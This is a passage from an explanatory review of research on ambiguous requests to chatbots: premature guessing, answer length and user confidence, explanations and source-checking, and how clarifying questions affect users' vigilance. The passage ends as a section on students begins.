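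Those attempts also make answers longer. In four of the tasks, final answers in the divided conversations tended to be 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct final programs were longer, averaging 850 characters instead of 668. Laban and Hayashi call this answer bloat. They think a model fills a gap with an assumption and then keeps the resulting material after the user supplies the real detail.

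Conversations with longer replies also had lower scores in five of the six tasks. The researchers compared conversations in which the same model worked on the same instruction, so harder problems can't explain this. Laban and Hayashi suggest that longer replies may contain more assumptions, but a model that is already confused may also write more.

The models in this study include GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate for current models.

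### When no fact settles the question

Unlike a user asked which Ronaldo they meant, a user describing a friend's odd behavior often can't resolve the ambiguity. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how firmly a model commits to an explanation of such behavior. The researchers wrote 604 short accounts. In one, Alex offers the narrator a concert ticket, smiles briefly and goes back to looking at a phone. Alex may be fond of the narrator or just polite. A clarifying question might bring out some background, but the user can't supply Alex's motive.

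Eight models first listed possible explanations. A simulated user then asked three more times what explained the behaviour, and finally said that they needed a clear answer, without ever adding facts about the event. When the user disclosed no mental health symptoms, the models presented 93.6% of their explanations as mere possibilities in the first reply and 60.7% in the last. The share they called likely rose from 1.6% to 34.2%.

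The wording of the requests probably explains much of this change, because the first asked for a list and the others asked what the model thought. The biggest shift came with the second request, and the models became more tentative again at the third. A fairer comparison uses only the last request, with and without the conversation before it. Fong and colleagues found that models expressed more certainty when the conversation was included.

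Strong certainty was still rare, at about 5% of explanations in both the first and last replies. DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, with its share rising from 2.5% to 18.3%. Choosing a likely explanation isn't necessarily a fault when someone asks for one, as long as the model clearly labels it as a guess. The study didn't test whether the firmer replies changed what users believed.

### Don't people guess too?

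People also act on unclear instructions without asking, so it may be unreasonable to expect a model to ask every time. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. The conversations contained 40 references with more than one possible meaning, such as "the previous one". The builders almost never asked about these references, but many of them were harmless, as when the instructor said "that's perfect" without specifying what "that" was.

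The human builders mostly asked about the task, such as whether to repeat a pattern in other colours. The language models that Madge and colleagues tested asked more about ambiguous references and less about the task. Asking more questions would sometimes have helped the human builders. One misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to redo a lot of work, while a model given the same instruction asked whether it should mirror the blocks.

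This supports the objection up to a point. A good assistant shouldn't query every loose phrase, as the long conversations with GPT-5.4 show. But guessing is safer in Minecraft than in a chat, because the instructor can see each block as it is placed and builders often ask "like that?" to check their work. A chatbot's user sees only the answer, and may not realise that it rests on an assumption. People also seem to ask more in ordinary conversation. Laban and Hayashi cite an analysis of conversation logs which found that people were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions.

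Tests with simulated users obscure the difference between visible and silent guesses. Dutta's simulated user knows exactly what they want and immediately corrects every wrong assumption, so a bad guess usually adds one more turn. A real user who receives the total for the wrong Ronaldo might believe it. The simulation therefore probably understates the harm of a silent guess.

The measurement could also be wrong about how much questions bother users. The simulated user never loses patience or gives up, and the formulas penalize repeated and irrelevant questions without evidence of their effect on real people. Dutta and colleagues describe the three counts as proxies for dissatisfaction. Measuring how real users react to clarifying questions requires separate experiments.

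The rules of a simulation can also change which behaviour looks best. Dutta's simulated user will answer several questions in one message, so asking everything at once is efficient. Laban and Hayashi's reveals at most one fact per turn, so a model that asks three good questions still gets only one answer. Laban and Hayashi argue that their simulation is otherwise easier than real life, because the user always supplies everything the model needs by the end.

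## Does a longer answer make users trust it more and check it less?

A simulated user catches every wrong assumption because researchers have told it the right one, but people who ask a model a factual question usually don't know the answer and have to judge the reply by its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reply's length affects that judgment. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025, Steyvers described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" in an announcement by UC Irvine (2025).

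The researchers showed 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some people saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models gave by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in wording and length. The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). There were also three lengths:

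| Version | How the researchers made it | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Long | No instruction about length | 64 to 115 words, depending on the model |
| Short | An instruction to use as few words as possible | 24 to 34 words |
| No explanation | Only the answer and how sure the model was | 9 words |

Each person saw a question only once, in one of the nine versions. The researchers balanced the versions across people, so harder questions didn't end up with one particular length.

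People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. For short explanations against none, it was over 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, so these don't show how large the differences in confidence were.

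### Does the extra confidence help?

Higher confidence would be welcome if the answers deserved it. Steyvers and colleagues checked this with two measures. The first is calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. If someone is 70% sure of each of ten answers, about seven should be right. To measure calibration, the researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

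ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |average confidence in group m − accuracy in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and users' confidence track the model's accuracy. For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen letter relative to the other letters. Users don't normally see this probability.

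The second measure is discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever one's overall level of confidence. To measure it, the researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer got more confidence / all pairs

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and the users'.

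Suppose a model answers four questions and gets two right. Here is its own confidence in each answer, with that of a reader who sees either short or long explanations:

| | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Average | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| Reader, short explanations | 70% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Reader, long explanations | 90% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 75% | 0.5 |

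The long explanations add 20 points to the reader's confidence in every answer. With all four answers in one group, the reader's calibration error rises from 0.05 to 0.25, while the model's is 0. Discrimination stays the same because the reader still ranks the four answers in the same order. The reader is still more confident in one wrong answer, at 80%, than in one right answer, at 60%.

The real results had the same pattern. In the first experiment, the models' own confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the default explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. In the second, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" often came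 before a wrong answer.

One of the study's examples shows why an explanation may not help. Two carts collide and stick together, and the question is what they have in common immediately afterwards. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but one of its short explanations gave the false reason that velocity, rather than momentum, is conserved in collisions. A reader who knew enough physics to spot the mistake probably wouldn't have needed the model's answer.

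The study also found that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. This finding needs some caution because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to asking chatbots easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, because the study used the same questions for every answer length.

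Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy. That habit can make sense with people, since someone who can give several reasons for an answer is often more likely to be right than someone who can give none, but a language model can produce reasons for almost anything. The model also wrote the long explanations separately instead of padding the short ones, so the experiment measures the effect of the extra words together with whatever they added.

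An answer's wording was a better guide than its length. Both gaps were narrower in the cases where "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" happened to match the model's real confidence. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because people rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

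### What happens when an answer comes with an explanation?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both what people did with an answer and how sure they felt. They gave 308 people yes-or-no questions, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?", each with an answer from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources, or both. Each person answered eight questions, one for each combination of correct or wrong answer, explanation or none, and sources or none.

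These are the results for answers without sources:

| | Right, answer only | Right, with explanation | Wrong, answer only | Wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

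Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, the share of people who answered correctly fell from 21.8% without an explanation to 17.2% with one. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, so the explanations evidently did little to help them spot wrong answers.

People agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

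The fall in follow-up questions is harder to interpret. Participants may have had fewer questions because the explanation answered them, or because they had stopped looking for problems. They also knew they wouldn't see a reply, so this measures what they wanted to ask more than how they would behave in a real conversation.

Adding an explanation changes an answer's content as well as its length. For the question about Brazil, the explanation supplied the populations of the country and the continent and worked out the percentage. To isolate length, the researchers would have needed an equally long version that gave no reasons, such as one padded with small talk. The answer without an explanation was also unusually bare. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no explanation, so part of the effect may come from suspicion of one-sentence replies.

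Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, compared brief explanations with detailed ones. They asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, then showed them GPT-4's label and an explanation. The odds that a person would change their classification were about three times as high with a detailed explanation. For example, if 10% of people changed their classification after a brief explanation, about 25% would do so after a detailed one. But an article's political leaning is partly a matter of opinion, so the change isn't necessarily over-reliance. The detailed explanations also contained more arguments, so length alone may not account for the difference.

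### Is a medium-length answer best?

A medium-length answer might be safest if short ones leave out too much and long ones overwhelm the reader. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an analysis and conclusion by GPT-5, and asked whether the model's response was correct. One problem was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes something about democracies in the past.

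Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning alone. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. Their statistical model gave these probabilities that a person would judge a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
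| Wrong response | 0.25 (0.13–0.42) | 0.54 (0.36–0.71) | 0.31 (0.17–0.49) |
| Correct response | 0.72 (0.53–0.85) | 0.81 (0.72–0.88) | 0.80 (0.54–0.93) |

People seem to have caught about half of the errors in medium-length responses, but only a quarter to a third of those in short and long ones. Friedman and colleagues call medium length a potential "sweet spot".

The evidence for it is thin. The seven wrong responses were split among three groups, an average of just over two each, so one unusually obvious error could account for much of the medium group's advantage. Each problem also came with a response of only one length, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of the problem. The statistical model allows for some problems being harder than others, but it can't do this reliably with so few problems.

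The intervals for wrong responses also overlap, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that, if length had no effect, a gap as large as the one between medium and short would occur about 2% of the time. For medium and long, the figure is about 7%. Neither figure is adjusted for making several comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one gap will look meaningful.

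The range of lengths was narrow too. Half the responses had 70 words or fewer, and the longest had 150, which many chatbot answers exceed. A "long" response in this study could be shorter than GPT-3.5's median long explanation in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, which was 115 words.

The errors were also unusual in that the reasoning was intact, so a careful reader could catch each one by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow. One participant said that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a model makes a real mistake, its reasoning often supports the wrong conclusion, so there is no switch to notice. A better test would use 50-, 100- and 150-word versions of every problem's response, all containing the same information. Friedman and colleagues propose something close to this for future work.

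### Do explanations always raise confidence?

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether a fluent explanation can raise confidence even when its content is useless. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model explained each forecast. Judges then estimated how far off the forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw no explanation, some saw the one written for that forecast, and some saw one written for a different week.

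| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation for a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy. The mismatched explanation raised confidence almost as much as the right one, although its effect fell just short of statistical significance. In another test, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts. The judges identified these forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% with one.

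However, the judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. Language models have their own biases as judges, including length bias, so these results are only a reason to run the same test on people, which Lukassen and colleagues say is the necessary next step.

Some experiments with people suggest the same thing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose at the last stage even though their accuracy didn't. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so part of the rise in confidence could come from having another chance to think about the question.

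*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing separate conditions. Explanations appeared to make people rely more on an AI's predictions, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed accurate predictions more often than inaccurate ones. The extra reliance probably didn't improve accuracy because people who saw explanations followed the AI less selectively.

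The results of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) are less worrying. People's average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict and 5.78 with no explanation. These differences could easily be due to chance. People were also slightly more confident when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong.

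*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that the length of a chatbot's answers didn't predict how much they persuaded people. This is weak evidence against an effect of length, because tailoring the answers to the user made them only 21 words longer, and it also changed their content and made them easier to read. Still, the result shows that a small increase in length doesn't reliably make an answer more convincing.

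Explanations therefore don't raise confidence in every task. They seem most likely to raise it when people know little about the subject and the alternative is an answer with no reasons, as in the experiments by Steyvers and Kim.

### How much do people read and check?

A long answer could reduce checking because people don't read all of it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked where people looked while they read model answers and found that the early part got more attention than the rest. The pattern depended on the layout. When two answers were side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but in the left-hand answer they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Readers may still have read the later parts, and these data don't show whether they missed errors there.

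Kim and colleagues recorded how long each question took. With no sources, an explanation added about 2 seconds when Theta was right and about 10 seconds when it was wrong. The explanation for the question about Brazil has 81 words, which would take roughly 16 to 19 seconds to read at the speeds in the eye-tracking research on news articles. People may have skimmed, but the recorded time also included writing any follow-up question, and far fewer people wrote one after reading an explanation. Spending less time typing could have offset the time they spent reading.

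Opening a source is a stricter sign of checking. In Kim's experiment, people clicked on at least one link for 28% of the answers that had sources but no explanation. With an explanation, the figure fell to 25% for right answers and 22% for wrong ones. Explanations may discourage checking, but this decrease could be due to chance. A much clearer finding is that most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link.

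In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found even less checking when 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Participants checked a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had any. They trusted answers more when citations were present, but trusted an answer less if they had checked its citations. People may check because they are already suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they find. The researchers cut every answer to at most three sentences, so long answers can't explain the low rate of checking.

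People can also check by asking the model itself. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 cases in which a user had replied to a claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support, asked whether the claim was true or disputed it. This figure leaves out people who never replied and any searches users did elsewhere. The answers also gave users little to inspect, since about 32% of the chatbots' messages referred to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The researchers adjusted for answer length instead of studying its effect, so the study doesn't show whether people question long answers less.

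Checking a long answer thoroughly does take a lot of effort. Mei, Liu and colleagues (*U-Lens*, July 2026) asked 12 people to think aloud while reading long answers and to mark anything doubtful. The participants tended to search the web for names, dates and numbers, and to ask the model about vague statements or unfamiliar terms. When a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely checked every claim in it. They instead asked for a new version or a summary, consulted another model or gave up on the passage. They let some doubts go if the point was unimportant or hard to verify.

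Extra detail made these readers more suspicious in some places. They distrusted very exact dates and figures, and when many facts came close together, they suspected that at least one was wrong. However, Mei and colleagues had asked them to look for doubtful passages. Readers who aren't looking for errors may trust the same details more, which would fit the finding that longer explanations raise confidence.

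The researchers then built a tool that marks the parts of an answer most worth checking and explains what might be wrong with them. Eighteen people used it to check one long answer, and used a simpler system that put a confidence label on each sentence to check another. They could make only five checks per answer. With the new tool, they took 22 minutes instead of 29 and wasted an average of 0.13 checks, instead of 1.75, on material without errors. Their judgments were right more often (72.5% versus 62.5%), but that difference could be due to chance. Six people worried that going straight to the marked parts gave them a fragmented understanding of the answer. One of them said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

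Professionals may judge long answers differently from people with no knowledge of the subject. The engineers in Hu and colleagues' study often found a model's padded answers readable, but the study didn't test whether the extra text led them to accept mistakes.

### When does a longer answer help people check?

The case for longer answers is that an explanation gives the reader something to check. It may contain a claim the reader knows is false or a step that doesn't follow. Without an explanation, the reader can only accept the answer, reject it or look elsewhere.

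The most favourable evidence comes from Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to decide whether difficult claims were true, such as one about the number of Neptune's moons. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read a ChatGPT explanation were right 74% of the time and took about a minute per claim. Another group, who read ten Wikipedia paragraphs averaging 188 words each, were about as accurate, at 73%, but took two and a half minutes per claim.

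The explanations saved time, but the gain in accuracy doesn't show that people used them to check the claims. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so someone who always followed it would have done slightly better than the people who read its explanations. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for those who read Wikipedia. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation added. Experiments that also tested an AI's answer alone have mixed results. Adding an explanation didn't improve accuracy in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* or *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In Kim's experiment, when answers had no sources, average accuracy was slightly higher with an explanation (47.7%) than without one (44.5%).

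Relying more on a model can still be a good idea if the model is usually right. In Kim's experiment, an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 percentage points for right answers and by 4.6 for wrong ones. If those effects stayed the same for a model that is right in a share p of cases, the change in users' accuracy, in percentage points, would be:

Change = 11.0 · p − 4.6 · (1 − p)

For Theta, which was right half the time, the gain is 3.2 points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it would be about 9.4 points. This is only an illustration, since people may treat a more reliable model differently and the gap between 11.0 and 4.6 could partly be chance. But it shows how explanations can improve people's overall results while making them worse at catching the remaining errors.

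Explanations help people catch wrong answers when they visibly contradict themselves. In Kim's experiment, three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT generated for wrong answers did so. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, so something else about those questions might have contributed to the difference.

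Extra text can also help if it argues against the answer. Si and colleagues gave one group two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false. This significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, although the group was no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia passages. The second explanation made the text longer, so the improvement must come from its content.

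Showing evidence for each claim doesn't always change how much people rely on a model. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a system that links the claims in an answer about research papers to the supporting evidence. Participants reported trusting the model less when they used the system, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

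Links to sources did more in Kim's experiment. This table shows how often people gave the correct answer with each version of Theta's reply:

| | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

People caught the most errors when Theta gave a one-sentence answer with three links. Adding an explanation helped when Theta was right but hurt when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's sources.

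## Do clarifying questions help the people who are asked them?

Clarifying questions are the usual remedy for premature resolution, but Su and Cardie found that models rarely ask them by default. People who answer these questions generally feel better served, and the model's answers suit them better. But they also seem to check the model's answers less, even when those answers contain mistakes.

### When is a question worth asking?

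A question is useful if the reply changes the answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value like this:

Value of a question = expected quality of the best answer after the user replies − expected quality of the best answer without asking

Suppose that 70% of people who ask how long to cook an egg mean boiled and 30% mean fried, and that an answer scores 1 if it covers the right method and 0 if it doesn't. A model that guesses "boiled" scores 0.7 on average. If it first asks "Boiled or fried?", it scores 1, so the question is worth 0.3. Asking about the colour of the shell is worth 0, because the reply wouldn't change the answer. This calculation leaves out the user's time.

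Pranav M R and colleagues used this idea to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions before it wrote a description for an image generator. In simulations, they hid some details of a photograph and let the model ask one question per missing detail. Before training, its descriptions included 14.8% of the hidden details when it asked nothing and 27.7% when it asked questions. After training, they included 78.2% when it asked questions.

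The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with both versions of the model, answering as many questions as they liked, up to 15 per image. With the trained version, people answered fewer questions (2.8 per image instead of 4.9) and finished sooner (440 seconds instead of 534), and the questions brought the images closer to the photographs. But the conversations contained more words, because both the questions and the replies were longer. Both versions asked questions, so this experiment can't show whether people would have preferred none.

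### Do people prefer a model that asks?

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with each of two chatbots, in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies. The other was a version trained to ask such questions, which did so in 88%.

People preferred the version that asked clarifying questions on helpfulness, relevance of questions, tailoring to their situation and understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use or efficiency, or on which chatbot they would choose next time. The two versions also had different layouts, which may account for some of the preference. The ratings are opinions and don't show whether the medical information was right.

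The new layout put questions and answers in separate columns. In earlier interviews, Sayres and colleagues had found that people overlooked questions in long answers. Only one of the ten people replied directly to the questions, and another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". When a different version asked questions for several turns before answering, all ten replied.

### An answer that fits the preference and breaks the rule

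In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully people read an answer after replying to clarifying questions. Half of the 180 participants replied to two questions before getting each answer, and the other half replied to none. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as buying earbuds, renting an apartment or booking a group dinner.

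Each decision had three parts. Each part had a fixed requirement stated in the user's request and a choice the request left open. The researchers prepared the answers in advance, with one paragraph for each part. Each person saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one.

In one of the decisions, the user is buying a smart lock. It must have a keypad and be installed within a week, and a neighbour must be able to get in for eleven daily visits to look after a cat. The assistant might ask whether the user wants to fit the lock themselves or pay for someone to do it. If they choose to fit it themselves, both the correct and the faulty paragraph recommend this, at no cost. In the correct paragraph, the lock is installed within five days. The faulty paragraph adds that "the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive", so its recommendation matches the preference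 the user has just given but misses the deadline.

The assistant asked about only two of the three parts. Each person in the question group saw one error in a part the assistant had asked about and one in a part it hadn't. Each error appeared equally often in both kinds of part, so the result can't be due to some errors being easier to spot.

### What the questions changed

People could accept an answer unchanged or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant.

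| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrote a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Named the error in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
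| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The differences in opening sources and naming errors could be due to chance. The other differences are probably real, though several are modest. The review time doesn't include the time people spent answering the questions, so the whole conversation may not have been shorter. General trust in the assistant didn't clearly differ between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

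With clarifying questions, people accepted correct answers 15 percentage points more often and faulty ones 13 points more often. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew only from 22 points to 24. The questions made people more willing to accept an answer but hardly any better at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

The location of the error made a large difference:

| Faulty answers | No questions | Error in a part not asked about | Error in a part asked about |
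|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the error | 38% | 37% | 23% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more faulty answers than people who had answered none, mostly when the error was in a part the questions had addressed. When the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, the two groups behaved much alike.

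Some people may have noticed an error but not corrected it. At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked whether people had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where people said yes, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. A few of these people may have missed the error and been unwilling to admit it.

### Did people feel understood, or did the answers just fit better?

Zheng and colleagues explain the result partly through conversational grounding, in which people ask questions, reply and acknowledge the replies to establish that they have understood each other well enough to carry on. Someone who tells the assistant that they will fit the lock themselves, and then sees that choice in the answer, has the usual evidence of being understood. They may then regard installation as settled, although the question was not about the deadline.

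The questionnaire responses fit this account. People who had answered clarifying questions said they felt better understood, saw less need to double-check, and had fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of.

Another possibility is that people checked less because the answers suited them better and so needed less checking. This is partly true. When no questions were asked, the researchers settled the open choices at random, so people often got an option they didn't want. People asked for a different option because of taste after 19% of answers without questions and 11% of answers with them. That 8-point fall could account for a good part of the 14-point rise in overall acceptance, from 46% to 60%.

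However, an answer that misses a deadline is unacceptable even if it fits better. Both groups received two faulty answers out of three, so checking the requirements was just as worthwhile after the questions as without them. Differences in taste also can't directly explain why people named fewer errors in the parts they had discussed. When a faulty answer's error was in one of those parts, people were 14 points less likely to name it, but only 4 points less likely to ask for a different option (9% versus 13%).

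The fit could still have made people less attentive. People have little reason to read carefully when a paragraph recommends what they have just chosen. They are more likely to reread a recommendation they don't want, and may then notice the two-week wait. In the question group, paragraphs on the parts discussed always matched the person's choice, and the remaining paragraph matched only by chance. Zheng and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate this explanation from grounding, and suspect both contributed.

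A little evidence suggests that the exchange itself matters. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on search, describes a study of voice queries in which clarification improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. The study did not look at how carefully people checked the answers. A direct test would have the assistant either ask questions and ignore the replies, or ask nothing and tailor its answers to preferences people had given elsewhere. If people missed just as many errors in answers tailored without questions, the fit of the answers alone would be enough to explain the result.

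### Would the same thing happen in real use?

The participants sent a prewritten request about an imaginary purchase, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. They would probably take more care choosing a lock for their own door. But they were also reminded to compare each answer with the requirements, which ordinary users aren't. Nobody received a reply to their follow-up requests, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the errors later in a longer conversation.

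The questions were also unusually good. The researchers had chosen the best of three candidates for each part, and people rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. Poor questions might not reassure people in the same way. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on web search in which poor clarifying questions made searching harder.

The main experiment covers only one kind of error, broken requirements. The researchers left out factual errors because only one of the 21 people in a pilot study spotted one, while six spotted a broken requirement. People may miss most factual errors whether or not the assistant asks a question.

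In real conversations, clarifying questions might also lead the model to make more errors while its users become less watchful, since Laban and Hayashi found that models did worse when details arrived over several turns. Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers could have the system run extra checks on the parts it has asked about.

The clarifying questions in Zheng's experiment were about preferences, and each request was already clear. If someone asks "Who played Annie?" and the model asks which film they mean, the user's reply settles what the original question meant. The model could still name the wrong actress, but the experiment doesn't show whether being asked would make the user less likely to check the answer.

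### Stating the assumption or answering every reading

A model can avoid the extra turn by covering several readings or stating which one it assumed. An answer about cooking eggs that covers both boiling and frying already scores 1 under the formula above, so asking first would add nothing.

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) had three people compare two ways of handling each of 100 ambiguous questions: seeing the answers to every interpretation, or replying to a clarifying question first. For "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?", the clarifying question was whether the user meant the film, the book or the musical. A majority preferred the clarifying question for 59 of the questions and the full list for 33, with no majority for the other eight. All three chose the list for only five questions, none with more than three interpretations. But the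 questions weren't their own, so they may have underestimated how annoying the delay would be.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, propose responding to an ambiguous request with a list of up to five readings, each stated beside its answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", one answer would apply the budget to both genres and the other only to thrillers. People confirmed that the stated readings made sense, but the researchers didn't test whether the format helped users.

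Seeing the possible readings of a request can help people work out what they want. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), 12 people used a visual tool that displayed possible readings of a database request. Several hadn't realised that the request was ambiguous until they used the tool. One hadn't noticed that "lasting two hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. Five people found a reading they considered more useful than the one they had intended. A clarifying question that lists the options might have the same benefit.

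The evidence on stated assumptions is less encouraging. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), 18 people analysed data with three AI tools. Two listed the AI's assumptions and let people edit them, and the third was an ordinary chat. The researchers chose tasks on which the AI always made two mistakes unless someone intervened, such as overlooking sub-brands when asked for the best-rated Nivea products.

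People felt more in control with the editable assumptions and found the results easier to check, but they didn't clearly catch more mistakes. They called a task finished when it still had a mistake in it 13 times with the chat, and 10 and 8 times with the other two tools. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study had so few people that it could also have missed a real improvement.

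The chat also showed some of its assumptions, but people couldn't edit them there. One participant tended to "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Users can't edit the assumptions stated in an ordinary chatbot's answer either, so some may accept them just as readily.

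## Do long explanations help or hinder students?

Most people who ask a chatbot a practical question want an answer they can use straight away. Students also have to work without the chatbot later, usually in an exam. An explanation can be accurate, and students can like it, but it still fails if they can't solve the next problem on their own.

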